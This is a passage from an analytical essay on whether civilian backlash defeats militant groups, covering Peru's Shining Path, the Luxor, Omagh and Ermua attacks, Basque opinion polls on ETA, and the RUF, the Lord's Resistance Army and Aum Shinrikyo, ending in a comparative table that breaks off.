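The revolt in the Tulumayo basin, a potato-growing area in the neighbouring region of Junín, shows that it could take little killing to turn people against the Shining Path. The group controlled the area from 1987, after the police fled. It executed opponents, but people put up with it as long as they could sell their crops in the next valley. Late in 1989 the group blocked the road and banned trade. By December people were going hungry and some had begun to plot. The group found and killed the first organisers, but others took their place.

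In January 1990 a delegation of villagers asked the army for help, but the army distrusted them and refused. The villagers fought anyway and lost eight people in their first clash. In March they ambushed a Shining Path column, killed nine of its members and carried the heads to the barracks in the city of Huancayo to prove whose side they were on. The army then began to work with them. Within three months all 48 communities in the basin had patrols, some because the organisers and the army had given them an ultimatum, and the Shining Path left for good.

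These villagers began their revolt without the kind of protector that the tribes of Anbar had needed. They had an unusual advantage, because the party had spent two years training them in ambushes, camouflage and explosives, and some of its local militia leaders joined them. Their revolt shows that a group can also provoke people to organise against it by ruining their livelihoods, since indiscriminate killing was not the immediate cause.

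### Guns and numbers

Officers had given some patrols weapons from the beginning, and President Alan García personally handed out about a hundred shotguns in the Apurímac valley. His successor, Alberto Fujimori, legalised the patrols in November 1991 as "self-defence committees" under military control. The army eventually distributed 15,179 guns to them.

In 2003 the military told the commission that there were about 8,000 committees with 500,000 members. Those figures are unreliable, because the official list included many unarmed patrols from northern Peru that had formed to stop cattle thieves. They would also mean that the number of committees had doubled since 1993, when the war was already dying down. Even if there were only 4,000 committees, the army's guns would average fewer than four per committee, though many patrols bought their own. As with Algeria's state-armed militias, membership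 is a poor guide to how many people had turned against the rebels, because so many members had no choice about joining.

By the early 1990s, the patrols and the army had removed the Shining Path from the main areas it had held in Ayacucho and four other regions. Violence took time to fall after peasants took up arms. The worst years in the Apurímac valley were 1984 to 1986, just after the patrols formed there, because the Shining Path made the patrols its main target and the patrols also killed people.

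The patrols' victims included many civilians. Witnesses accused the patrol leaders in Quinua district of 26 murders. In September 1993 a patrol of Asháninka, an indigenous people of the central jungle, killed ten settlers who had refused to form their own patrol. Other patrols used the war as cover to raid their neighbours for cattle. Fumerton found that villages that had organised on their own initiative often made defence pacts with one another, while some villages that soldiers had forced to organise used their patrols to pursue old land disputes. Armed civilians took part in 409 of the 8,202 violent incidents (about 5%) that the commission recorded in Ayacucho. Many patrols, perhaps most, never left their own community's land.

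### The capture of Guzmán

On 12 September 1992, police detectives arrested Guzmán in Lima. The *Abbreviated Version of the Final Report of the Peruvian Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, a summary by the International Center for Transitional Justice, describes the Shining Path as falling into disarray only after his arrest. If so, patient police work in the capital was decisive, and the revolt of the villages was of minor importance.

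The arrest cannot explain the party's defeat in the Ayacucho countryside, which had mostly happened by then. The patrols had won in the Apurímac valley and the Tulumayo by 1990. In *Between Two Fires*, a doctoral thesis on civilian resistance in Peru, Zech calls the self-defence forces crucial to defeating the insurgency, and the commission credits them with the party's first strategic defeat in rural areas.

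Despite losing these areas, the party still had its national leadership in 1992 and was still attacking Lima and other cities. Guzmán's arrest broke the national organisation, which the patrols could not do, partly because the party had built itself around obedience to him. A year later he asked the government for a peace agreement. Many of his followers were disillusioned, and a faction under Ramírez Durand fought on without him. The commission lists police intelligence, the patrols, the army's improved strategy and the support of ordinary citizens as causes of the defeat. Nobody can say whether the party would have recovered in the highlands, as it did after 1985, if Guzmán had stayed free.

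Fighting continued in the jungle after the arrest, and patrols and soldiers did not break up most of the Shining Path's camps there until about 1995. The group had held villagers in these camps by force to grow its food and fill its ranks after other villagers turned against it. In October 1993, the captives in one camp in the Apurímac valley killed their commanders and walked to an army base. All of them were anaemic, and some three-year-olds were too malnourished to walk.

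## Single attacks that turned opinion: Luxor, Omagh and Ermua

Peruvian villagers took years to drive out the Shining Path, but writers on terrorism also describe cases in which a group gives up soon after a single attack shocks the public. Their examples include the massacre of tourists at Luxor in Egypt and the bombing of Omagh in Northern Ireland, both of which Cronin treats as targeting errors. They also cite the murder of an Ermua town councillor by the Basque separatist group ETA. All three attacks caused great anger, and all three groups observed a ceasefire within two years. But the Egyptian group's leaders had announced theirs before the attack, and the other two did not last.

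### Luxor

The Gama'a al-Islamiyya (Islamic Group) wanted to overthrow the Egyptian government and helped assassinate President Anwar Sadat in 1981. It drew much of its support from poor neighbourhoods. MERIP's *What Does the Gama'a Islamiyya Want Now* (2010), based on an interview with the group's main writer, Najih Ibrahim, describes how the group punished thieves and drug dealers where the police were no help. This appealed to students and labourers who had moved away from the tribes that would once have protected them.

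The group attacked tourists to damage the economy, and in April 1996 it killed eighteen of them at a hotel near the pyramids. By 1997 nearly all its founders were in prison, and its other leaders were in Europe or Afghanistan. On 5 July 1997 the prisoners issued an "Initiative to Stop the Violence", as First Things' *Can Muslims Reject Violence* (2015) recounts. According to The Irish Times' *Rifts among militants increase the risks*, the leaders abroad declared their confidence in the prisoners but hinted that the government might be behind the statement.

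On 17 November, six gunmen posing as police officers attacked visitors at the Temple of Hatshepsut in Luxor, killing 58 foreign tourists and four Egyptians. The prisoners' announcement came four and a half months before the massacre, so public revulsion at the killings cannot have caused it. Some accounts get the order wrong. The Irish Times' *Egypt set to accept rehabilitation of militants*, for example, places Luxor a few months before the first ceasefire call and says the attack had alienated much of the group's remaining support.

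The prisoners had other reasons to stop. Al Jazeera's *Egypt's al-Jamaa plays a different tune* reports that the security forces had already crippled the group outside the prisons. Ibrahim later said that the group had been almost free to preach under Sadat but had also wanted political power: "we killed Sadat and lost the state and the da'wa [preaching]". Police were watching him closely when he said this, but his account fits the group's position in 1997.

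*Luxor massacre*, an online encyclopedia article, says exiled leaders are thought to have instigated the attack to undermine the prisoners' ceasefire initiative. They may also have hoped to provoke repression that would win the group new support.

Revulsion at Luxor could still have helped the prisoners win the argument. After the attack the group promised more violence, but Amnesty International (1998) reported the following September that there had been no further killing on that scale. In March 1999, sixteen months after Luxor, the group as a whole adopted a ceasefire, which it largely kept. Ordinary Egyptians had good reason to be angry because many lived off tourism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Jamaat al-Islamiyya* cites an official estimate that in 1998 the attack cost Egypt half its usual $3.7 billion in annual tourist revenue.

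It is hard to say how much this anger mattered. Egyptians protested against terrorism after the massacre, but there seem to be no polls showing how far opinion of the Gama'a fell, or whether it fell in the neighbourhoods where the group had been popular. The government also stepped up its crackdown, which could have ended the attacks by itself. Most likely, defeat and imprisonment persuaded the jailed leaders to stop, and Luxor then made it harder for others in the group to defend carrying on.

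### Omagh

Hardliners who opposed the IRA's ceasefire left in late 1997 and formed the Real IRA. It had more than a hundred members by May 1998, according to *Inside The Real IRA*, a report in the Irish magazine Magill based partly on an interview with a member of the group's executive just after the Omagh bombing. The group was short of money and weapons, and had made little headway in the republican strongholds of Belfast and Derry. Most of its recruits came from the few nationalists who thought the IRA had gone soft, so it depended more on them than on Irish nationalists in general.

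Most nationalists already supported the peace agreement before the Omagh bombing. The parties in Northern Ireland reached the agreement on 10 April 1998, and in referendums on 22 May, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Irish Republic backed it. On 15 August the Real IRA left a car bomb in the centre of Omagh. It gave ambiguous warnings, and people moved towards the bomb. The explosion killed 29 people and injured more than 200.

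On 18 August the Real IRA admitted responsibility and, within hours, suspended its operations. In early September, just over three weeks after the bombing, it declared "a complete cessation of all military activity" (Bushe 2011, *Real IRA calls 'complete' cease-fire*). Public anger surely influenced the timing. The Independent described disarray and even panic in a group unprepared for such condemnation. A police source told Magill that the group's chief explosives engineer had argued for a ceasefire.

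But the Real IRA was in trouble before Omagh. Police in Ireland and Britain had foiled ten of its fourteen known operations that year, and informers had infiltrated it. The executive member said the leadership had been considering a ceasefire before the bombing. Magill saw documents showing that the Irish government had been negotiating with the group through a priest. The bombing therefore seems to have hurried a decision that the leaders might have reached anyway.

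The Irish National Liberation Army (INLA), another republican group, called a ceasefire on 22 August, a week after Omagh, but had planned it before the bombing. Documents seen by Magill show that thirty INLA prisoners had approved the plan in late May, and that the group had meant to announce it two months earlier. The group wanted to get prisoners released.

The peace agreement probably explains why outrage had so much effect in 1998. The executive member compared Omagh with Enniskillen, where an IRA bomb killed eleven people at a Remembrance Day ceremony in 1987. The public was furious then too, but the IRA fought on for almost seven years. By 1998 the IRA had its own ceasefire to protect and wanted the Real IRA gone. Phoblacht's *Omagh bomb group calls ceasefire* (1998), from a newspaper close to the IRA, reports that the IRA had told the group to disband "sooner rather than later". The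 comparison is imperfect, because the IRA of 1987 was far larger and better established than the Real IRA.

The ceasefire did not last. The Irish Times' *Dissident republicans link up in new group* found that Omagh had not changed the dissidents' view of the peace process, and that they were regrouping under another name. In September 2000 the Real IRA fired a rocket at the London headquarters of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and in 2009 it killed two soldiers in Northern Ireland. The Sunday Business Post said in 2007 that the dissidents had never recovered from the reaction to Omagh and had only a tiny fraction of nationalist support. However, the referendum suggests that they had little support even before the bombing, and the newspaper gives no polls from before and after it. Backlash may have kept the group small, but it did not end the group's attacks.

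### Why leaders disown attacks

Leaders of both groups tried to distance themselves from their members' attacks. The Gama'a claimed responsibility for Luxor but said it had meant only to take hostages, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. A month later its leaders disagreed about whether the group had carried out the attack, and in 2013 it denied any involvement. The Real IRA said it had not intended to kill civilians. The day after the Omagh bombing, the 32-County Sovereignty Committee, a political group aligned with the Real IRA, denied any connection with the bombers.

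The obvious motive for disowning a massacre is to shift blame away from the group. A supporter who believes that the massacre was an accident, or the work of a few men disobeying orders, has less reason to abandon the group. Max Abrahms and Justin Conrad reported in 2017 that militant groups are less likely to claim attacks on civilians than attacks on military targets, which is consistent with leaders fearing a backlash. But groups may also stay silent for other reasons, such as avoiding arrest or retaliation.

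When leaders disown an attack by saying that they cannot control their fighters, their ceasefire offers become less convincing. The Gama'a prisoners had this problem after Luxor. Disowning an attack may also fail to win people back. Francis Mackey, a spokesman for the Sovereignty Committee who lived near Omagh, condemned the bombing but went on defending other armed attacks, and other nationalists shunned him.

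Some denials may be true, because the Gama'a was scattered between prisons, Upper Egypt and several foreign countries. Amnesty reported that its leaders abroad had disowned certain attacks as the work of members cut off from the leadership. A denial is therefore better evidence that leaders feared losing support than it is evidence of who ordered an attack or how much support the group lost.

### Ermua

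ETA could not plausibly disown the murder of Miguel Ángel Blanco, because it had publicly threatened to kill him. Blanco was a 29-year-old councillor in Ermua for the People's Party (PP), which governed Spain. ETA kidnapped him on 10 July 1997 and gave the government two days to move ETA's prisoners to jails in the Basque Country. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bilbao to demand his release, but ETA shot him. *La sociedad vasca ante el terrorismo* (Castells Arteche, 2017) calls the march the largest demonstration the region had seen. Nearly six million people across Spain protested after the shooting, according to Time, and one Basque politician said that ETA had "committed suicide".

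The murder was selective. ETA chose Blanco because he was a PP councillor, although another of the party's councillors would have served its purpose as well. Outrage on this scale evidently does not require indiscriminate violence or many deaths. The deadline probably strengthened the reaction by giving people two days to learn Blanco's name and try to save him.

Most of those who marched had never supported ETA. The group drew its recruits and political support from a minority, represented by the party Herri Batasuna (HB), which won about 15% of the Basque vote. Much of its money came from extorting businesses, and this relied on fear rather than approval. ETA could therefore survive the hostility of most Basques as long as it kept this minority's support.

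The other Basque parties promised to isolate HB, and anonymous pamphlets in one town called for a boycott of businesses linked to ETA's supporters. But the moderate Basque Nationalist Party, which ran the regional government, feared that the anger would turn on all nationalists. It moved closer to ETA's demand for sovereignty, and The Irish Times' *Basques on collision course with Madrid* reports that in return ETA called a ceasefire in September 1998, fourteen months after the murder. So the backlash may have contributed to the truce, but only by frightening moderate nationalists into an alliance with ETA.

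That October, HB's successor won 14 of the 75 seats in the Basque parliament, the movement's best result. Many voters apparently wanted to reward the truce. ETA killed nobody in 1999 but ended the ceasefire and began killing again in 2000. Llera (2010), in *Public Opinion and Terrorism*, records 27 deaths that year, apparently including four of ETA's own members. In 2001 the party lost half its seats.

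### What Basques told pollsters

Surveys of Basque opinion go back to the late 1970s, which makes it possible to look for the effect of Blanco's murder. Sáez de la Fuente Aldama (2011), in *La opinión pública vasca ante la violencia de ETA*, gives the share of Basques who described ETA's members in favourable or hostile terms:

| Year | Patriots or idealists | Mad, terrorists, criminals or murderers |
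|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 23% | 32% |
| 1993 | 22% | 35% |
| 1996 | 24% | 53% |
| 1999 (truce) | 49% | 31% |
| 2003 | 24% | 59% |
| 2007 | 23% | 54% |

The hostile share rose by 18 percentage points between 1993 and 1996, before Blanco's murder in July 1997. During those years ETA began murdering PP politicians, and its young supporters burned buses and attacked opponents in the street. By 1999, two years after Blanco's murder, the hostile share had fallen below its 1993 level, and it recovered only after ETA resumed killing. These surveys may have missed a sharp rise just after the murder, but any such rise did not last through the truce. As in Jordan after the Amman bombings, people seem to have judged the group largely by its recent actions.

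The surveys also measured attitudes to ETA as a whole. The share of people who totally rejected it rose from 23% in 1981 to 45% in 1989 and 64% in 2003, then stayed at about that level. Part of the rise came from a drop in the share who gave no answer, from 48% in 1981 to 2% in 2003. Among those who did answer, total rejection rose from 44% to 65% over the same period, about half the increase seen among everyone surveyed.

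Many of the silent may have been afraid. Llera and Leonisio (2017), in *La estrategia del miedo*, describe a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority hide their views and so make that minority look smaller than it is. The changes in later surveys may therefore be partly due to people becoming less afraid to answer, as well as to people changing their minds. But fear was still widespread after the great marches. Llera reports that the share of Basques who found taking part in politics frightening reached 70% after the truce collapsed.

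### From protest to the end of ETA

The marches had a more lasting effect on organised opposition than on the polls. Llera calls the murder a watershed in mobilising people against ETA and drawing attention to its victims, and counts some 60 victims' groups that appeared across Spain between 1996 and 2005. A new Basque movement, Basta Ya ("Enough"), drew 10,000 people to a march in San Sebastián in February 2000 and 100,000 seven months later. Protesters also became more direct. Castells Arteche notes that their usual slogan changed from "Peace now and for ever" to "ETA no" after the truce. ETA responded to this counter-mobilisation by murdering two of Basta Ya's well-known collaborators.

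ETA announced the end of its armed campaign in October 2011, fourteen years after Blanco's death. In those years it had also come under pressure from the Spanish and French governments. Arrests in Spain of suspected members and collaborators rose from 75 in 2000 to 135 in 2001, and stayed above 120 in both 2002 and 2003. France, where ETA had once been safe, was helping to catch its leaders, and Spain had banned its political wing. ETA's attacks fell from 36 in 2000 to 16 in 2006.

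ETA also lost support among the people it depended on most, its political wing's voters. In the late 1990s about 60% of them supported it, either fully or with reservations. By November 2009 the figure was 19% among those who had cast spoiled ballots, as the banned movement had asked its followers to do. Llera links the drop to ETA's failed negotiations, especially the 2006 talks, which it wrecked by bombing Madrid airport and killing two people. If he is right, these voters turned away largely because ETA had ruined a chance of peace, about a decade after the Ermua murder brought others into the streets.

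In a November 2011 survey by the Universidad del País Vasco, Basques gave civil mobilisation the most credit for ending terrorism, rating its contribution at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for the police and French cooperation. Five years earlier, people in the rest of Spain had put the police first, at 6.9. These ratings are weak evidence of what ended ETA, because few people outside the police and ETA could know how much damage the arrests had done.

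## Groups that did not need local support: the RUF, the Lord's Resistance Army and Aum Shinrikyo

ETA eventually lost many of the voters it depended on. Some armed groups do not depend on local support, because they buy weapons with diamonds or get them from a foreign government, and fill their ranks by kidnapping. Losing it should do them little harm. Sierra Leone's Revolutionary United Front (RUF), Uganda's Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo all come close to this description, but they fared very differently. The RUF collapsed after eleven years. The LRA is apparently still abducting children after almost forty years, while Aum's violence ended about two months after its best-known attack.

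### What money does to a rebellion

In *Inside Rebellion*, the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein attributes the way rebels treat civilians to the resources their leaders had at the start. Leaders with money from minerals, drugs or a foreign patron can pay recruits immediately. Those without it can only promise rewards after victory, and people tend to believe such promises only from someone who shares their ethnicity, religion or ideology. Because leaders cannot see how committed a recruit is, the terms they offer largely decide who joins. Poor movements attract what Weinstein calls investors, who will take risks now for a distant reward, while rich movements attract consumers, who want their reward at once.

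Consumers are hard to discipline, because men who joined to loot will leave a commander who forbids it. Groups made up of consumers also have few local ties, so they often punish the wrong people. Villagers who expect to be robbed will not bargain with them, and when villagers resist, the fighters retaliate and the violence escalates. Weinstein argues that such groups rarely reform, since they cannot easily replace their members or change what civilians expect of them.

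Money from elsewhere also makes it cheaper to alienate people. In the model of Kikuta and colleagues, a group kills suspected informers once its control over a territory exceeds c/(s + c), where s is the cost of letting an informer escape and c is the cost of alienating supporters. With s = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 25% control. Suppose that diamonds now pay for the war and c falls to 0.05:

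0.05 ÷ (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 0.08

The group will now kill suspects at 8% control, when more than nine in ten of its victims are innocent. The threshold falls this far only if informers remain dangerous. If s and c both fell by three-quarters, it would stay at 25%.

A group can also need things from civilians without needing their consent. Weinstein interviewed a man from Maringuè in Mozambique about Renamo, a rebel movement with foreign backing. Renamo first arrived there in 1979 and killed seven people because their relatives supported the government. In 1982 it burned the guarded village where the man lived, and the local militia ran away. He and many of his neighbours then settled in an area under rebel influence because the government could not protect them. They gave the rebels food every week and hated doing so. Renamo depended on this food and could obtain it through fear alone.

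Weinstein's main evidence is a comparison of four organisations, based on interviews with nearly two hundred combatants and civilians:

| Organisation | Built on | Violence, in Weinstein's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army (NRA), Uganda | Ethnic ties | Selective |
| Renamo, Mozambique | Foreign patron | Indiscriminate and brutal |
| Shining Path, Peru, national organisation | Ideology | Selective |
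| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga Valley committee | Drug trade | Selective at first, later indiscriminate |

It is hard to accept that the national Shining Path used violence selectively, given the indiscriminate massacre at Lucanamarca. Poverty and ideology did not prevent the massacre, and may have made it more damaging to the party, which needed peasants to replace its losses. The Huallaga committee had drug money, and one of its leaders remained at large until 2012, twenty years after Guzmán's arrest.

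There are also exceptions among rich groups, such as Charles Taylor's rebels in Liberia, who provided security for civilians in many of the areas they held. Wealth seems to make restraint less necessary without ruling it out. Weinstein expects civilian resistance to make it steadily harder for abusive groups to operate. His theory covers rebels who want to capture a state, so it fits the RUF better than a sect like Aum.

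### Funding and sponsors across many groups

Weinstein also found that civil wars since 1945 had more combat-related deaths when rebels had contraband income or outsiders intervened on their side. That count includes soldiers and rebels, so it is a poor measure of how many civilians the rebels killed.

Fortna, Lotito and Rubin (2018), in *Don't Bite the Hand That Feeds*, addressed the question more directly by matching rebel groups in civil wars with records of terrorist attacks. They reasoned that groups that depended on local contributions would lose most by outraging local people. Groups that financed themselves with natural resources, such as drugs or gems, were more likely to use terrorism. The evidence that foreign sponsorship had the same effect was weaker.

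This supports the idea of dependence, but the causation could also run the other way, because a group that has already driven away its supporters has to find money elsewhere. The study also covers only whether groups attack civilians. Fortna examined separately whether the attacks caused them to lose the war.

The result may be weaker partly because foreign sponsors differ in what they will tolerate. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014), in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, agree with Weinstein that foreign money reduces a group's incentive to win people over, because the group no longer has to collect resources from them. But they treat the sponsor as an employer and the rebels as its agent. The sponsor pays rebels to hurt an enemy government and can stop paying if it dislikes their methods. Groups with democratic sponsors, or sponsors with strong human rights lobbies, were less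 likely to abuse civilians.

Wood explains in *Arming the Opposition* that courts, legislatures and voters can put pressure on a democratic government whose clients commit atrocities. When the Contras, American-backed rebels in Nicaragua, abused civilians in the 1980s, human rights groups protested and Congress banned military aid to them. The Reagan administration kept funding them in secret, so the pressure did not end American support. Democracies may also choose less brutal clients, in which case some of the difference in brutality existed before the funding began.

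A rebel group armed by a foreign sponsor therefore depends on that sponsor rather than on local people. It can ignore angry villagers, but it is in trouble if the sponsor loses interest, comes under pressure or falls. Public outrage in the sponsor's country may then matter more to the group than the anger of the people it is attacking.

### The Revolutionary United Front

The RUF invaded Sierra Leone from Liberia in 1991 under Foday Sankoh, a former army corporal, with Charles Taylor's backing. The RUF's Liberian allies supplied arms and ammunition in exchange for diamonds (Day 2019, *The Fates of African Rebels*). Its fighters cut off villagers' hands, burned villages and kept women as sexual slaves. Tufts University's *Sierra Leone* attributes most of the war's killings to the RUF.

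The RUF did not have to persuade many people to join. Humphreys and Weinstein (2004) surveyed 1,043 former combatants from the war's factions, and the great majority of those from the RUF said the group had abducted them. This fits the idea that the RUF could do without local goodwill, but it fits poorly with Weinstein's claim that rich groups abuse civilians because they attract opportunists, since most of these recruits did not choose to join. Opportunism may still explain their commanders' behaviour. *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2006), a later analysis of the same war, found that fighting units committed more abuse when they recruited with material rewards and lacked ways of punishing indiscipline.

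Villagers organised against the RUF because the army would not protect them. Day notes that Sierra Leoneans spoke of "sobels", soldiers by day and rebels by night. In the south and east, chiefs and villagers turned the Kamajors, traditional hunters of the Mende people, into a militia. They knew the forest paths the RUF used and could usually tell strangers from neighbours. By 1996 they were among the RUF's most effective opponents, and the government later brought them into a national Civil Defence Force. The Kamajors also murdered civilians they suspected of helping the rebels, and an international court convicted two of the force's leaders of war crimes.

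The Kamajors had help from the start of their most successful period. In 1995 the government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, which drove the RUF from the main diamond fields and then attacked its forest bases alongside the Kamajors. The company left in early 1997. That May, mutinous soldiers overthrew the government and invited the RUF to share power, so the rebels entered the capital, Freetown, without having won over its people. A Nigerian-led force forced them out in February 1998, but the RUF and its army allies fought their way back in January 1999 and killed thousands of residents.

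Public hatred had not been enough to finish the RUF by July 1999, when a peace agreement gave Sankoh the rank of vice-president and put him in charge of the country's minerals. The RUF broke the agreement in May 2000 by seizing about five hundred UN peacekeepers. When thousands of people marched on Sankoh's house in Freetown, his guards shot about twenty of them. He fled and was soon in custody. By this time British troops had landed to secure the city, and they went on to train a new army.

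The RUF's position outside the capital worsened over the next year. After the RUF raided Guinea, the Guinean army struck its bases from the air and supported local fighters against it. In May 2001 a UN ban on Liberian diamonds took effect, and Taylor was also fighting a rebellion in Liberia. That month the RUF began to disarm in earnest, supervised by a UN force that grew to about 17,500 troops.

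Day, who was an aid worker in the RUF's headquarters town when the war ended, instead calls the outcome a kind of "self-defeat", because the RUF still held large parts of the country in mid-2001 and had wasted several chances to share power. He thinks its leaders fared badly because they were political outsiders who lacked the connections that help other rebels bargain their way into government. His account usefully corrects the idea that British or Guinean soldiers simply beat the RUF. But the group had held territory and refused settlements for years, so these facts alone cannot explain why it gave up in 2001, after its sponsor had weakened and its enemies had multiplied.

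Backlash contributed to the RUF's decline through the Kamajors, who fought the group when the army would not. Losing ordinary people's approval mattered much less, because the RUF already had little of it. The full extent of its unpopularity became clear only when its fighters no longer had guns. Day recalls that civilians with sticks chased the RUF's "humanitarian coordinator" out of the diamond town of Kono. In the election of May 2002, the RUF's new party won about 2% of the vote and no seats.

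### The Lord's Resistance Army

The LRA came out of a conflict in which the government had alienated civilians first. In 1986 the NRA, the movement whose restraint Weinstein admires, took power in Uganda and pursued the defeated army into the north, home of the Acholi. According to the US Department of State's *Department of State Response to the Lord's Resistance Army* (2018), an internal history that it declassified in November 2026, the NRA treated Acholi civilians as enemies, and rebel groups formed to defend them. The NRA had been careful with villagers in its own heartland, who fed and hid it, but it was much harsher with people whose help it did not need. This suggests that its earlier discipline came partly from its dependence on civilians, as well as from the quality of its recruits.

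Joseph Kony, who claimed to receive orders from spirits, began fighting in 1987. He said he was defending the Acholi, but they became his main victims. In 1991 the government encouraged them to form militias known as arrow groups, after the bows and arrows that many members carried. The army handed out a few old rifles but did not stay to protect the Acholi, which left them as exposed as Kalyvas's villager. Kony's men retaliated by killing people or cutting off their lips, ears and hands.

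The LRA then found other sources of supplies and recruits, so it no longer needed any Acholi support. From about 1994 Sudan gave it weapons and bases, because Uganda was helping rebels in southern Sudan. The LRA also abducted tens of thousands of people, many of them children, to carry loads, fight and serve as commanders' "wives". It forced some of them to kill relatives or neighbours, which made them afraid to go home. The UN estimates that the group has caused more than 100,000 deaths, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

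Losing Sudan's support weakened the LRA but did not destroy it. In 2002 Sudan let the Ugandan army attack the group's bases there, and by 2006 the LRA had moved its headquarters to a forest in north-eastern Congo. It signed a truce with Uganda that August, but peace talks collapsed in 2008. In December Uganda attacked the forest camps with American support but failed to kill or capture Kony. His fighters scattered and killed hundreds of Congolese villagers over the following weeks. By then they lived mostly by looting, and a small group could feed itself that way almost anywhere with villages and no soldiers.

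The best-supported effort to catch Kony began with outrage in the United States, a country he had never threatened. American campaigners built popular support for action, Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring a plan, and President Barack Obama sent about a hundred military advisers in 2011. This was counter-mobilisation by people thousands of miles from the violence. According to the State Department's history, presidential interest was the main reason the mission continued despite competing priorities in Africa. The mission could not be sustained after Donald Trump took office in 2017. Kony was still free, partly because his pursuers had so much difficult terrain to search.

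The mission did more damage by persuading Kony's followers to leave. Aircraft dropped leaflets and broadcast messages from former fighters, while a Ugandan amnesty and Acholi traditions of forgiveness made it easier for them to return. By 2017 the LRA had only about a hundred fighters. It had never needed willing supporters outside its ranks, but it did need its captives to stay, and many stayed only because they thought they could not safely go home.

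In 2026 the LRA showed signs of a revival in the south-east of the Central African Republic. allAfrica's *UN Warns Pulling Peacekeepers From CAR Will Fuel Regional Chaos* (2026) reports that the UN linked suspected LRA fighters to 26 serious incidents there between June and September, including the abduction of 68 civilians, about forty of them children. Another militia also takes hostages in the region, so the LRA may not be responsible for every attack. People were still leaving the group. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), 46 former members and dependants, half of them children, flew home that June.

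### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Over a thousand of the Japanese members had given it all their property and moved into its communes. It ran businesses, including a successful chain of computer shops, and recruited graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine. It ran 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, and all lost badly.

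That defeat showed how few Japanese outside the sect supported it, but Aum did not need votes because it had money, land, laboratories and followers who regarded Asahara as a spiritual master. Asahara preached that a world war was coming and that only the faithful would survive, which made outsiders' disapproval easy to dismiss. Aum did depend on its own members, and it imprisoned or killed some who tried to leave. It also depended on the authorities leaving it alone, and its legal status as a religious corporation made the police cautious.

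Aum Shinrikyo's early crimes provoked little reaction because few people knew who had committed them. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for parents who wanted their children back from the sect, along with his wife and baby son. The family disappeared, and the police did not solve the case for almost six years. In June 1994 Aum released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land case against it. Eight people eventually died. The police and newspapers cast suspicion on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was in a coma. Public anger fell on Kono, who was himself a victim, and Aum had nine more months to prepare its attack on the Tokyo subway.

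On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo underground trains. The attack killed at least thirteen people and injured thousands. Two days later, some 2,500 police officers in protective clothing raided the sect's premises across Japan.

The police had planned the raids before the attack, so the raids did not begin as a backlash against it. The police were investigating the kidnapping of a Tokyo man whose sister had fled the sect, and had found evidence linking Aum to sarin. Aum's leaders learned that a raid was coming and apparently attacked the underground to disrupt it. The attack did remove any remaining hesitation about searching religious property and arresting members on minor charges. But the police were already preparing to act against Aum for selective crimes before most of the public knew it was dangerous.

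Members still at large tried to release cyanide gas at a busy Tokyo station on 5 May and sent a parcel bomb to the city governor's office, where it maimed an official. On 16 May the police found Asahara hiding in a small compartment in one of the sect's buildings. A court dissolved Aum's religious corporation that autumn, and the state executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018.

Many members left after 1995, and towns across Japan tried to keep out those who stayed by refusing to register them as residents. Yet Aum's successor groups still have well over a thousand members in Japan, so decades of almost universal hostility have not ended the religious following. The violence ended because police arrested the people who planned it and the sect lost its laboratories. Public opinion had not limited what the sect could do before then, either. Its attempts at biological weapons failed for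 technical reasons, and Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for their 2011 report *Aum Shinrikyo*, concluded that chemical weapons were the easier option for such a group.

### Finding and reaching the group

Aum was far richer than the LRA but more exposed. It had registered buildings, a large chemical plant and a widely recognised leader, all in a country with a strong police force. Once investigators knew whom to look for, they could reach the group within hours. The RUF also had fixed places to defend, because it relied on diamond fields. The LRA had given up almost everything that would tie it to one place, and its fighters could cross into another country when an army approached.

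These differences explain the three groups' fates better than differences in how much people hated them. Most of the people around each group opposed it, but only Aum faced a state that could arrest most of its leaders in a few months. The Kamajors could reach the RUF because they lived where it fought, but they could not cut off its supplies from Liberia. The Acholi often knew a lot about the LRA, but informing on it did them no good when soldiers were far away.

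Civilians can therefore still help the enemies of a group that does not need their willing support, because they see where it goes. On 12 September 2026, attackers thought to belong to the LRA entered three villages near Bangassou, in the Central African Republic, and abducted 44 people. According to allAfrica's *Centrafrique* (2026), some residents escaped to the town and raised the alarm, and the government sent troops. The attackers released 31 captives, but the other 13, all children, were still missing five days after the attack.

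## What the cases share, and what data on many groups show

All nine militant groups in the cases above killed civilians and provoked some form of backlash. They differed in how much they depended on the people they harmed and in what else was going wrong for them.

| Group | Dependence on the people it harmed | Attribution | Protector | Main backlash | Rival explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
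| GIA | High | Disputed | Army and militias, often absent | Allies left, villages took up arms | Oil income, army, amnesty | Collapsed |
| AQI | High in Anbar | Clear to the tribes | American troops, reliable only from late 2006 | Tribal revolt | Surge, pay, Sunni losses in Baghdad | Retreated, then returned as Islamic State |
| Shining Path | High | Clear, though the army also killed | Army, itself abusive | Village patrols | Guzmán's arrest, army pressure to join patrols | Lost the highlands, then broke up |
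| Gama'a al-Islamiyya | Some, in poor districts | Clear at first, denied later | Strong state | Public anger of unknown extent | Defeat and prison before Luxor | Gave up violence |
| Real IRA | Low, except on a few hardliners | Clear | Strong state | Condemnation, pressure from the IRA | Informers, peace agreement | Brief ceasefire |
| ETA | Low, except on a committed minority | Clear | Strong state, unable to guard everyone | Marches, later the loss of its own voters | Arrests, French cooperation | Gave up 14 years after Ermua |
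| RUF | Low | Blurred by soldiers who also looted | Kamajors, foreign troops | Local militias | Weakened sponsor, foreign armies | Disarmed |
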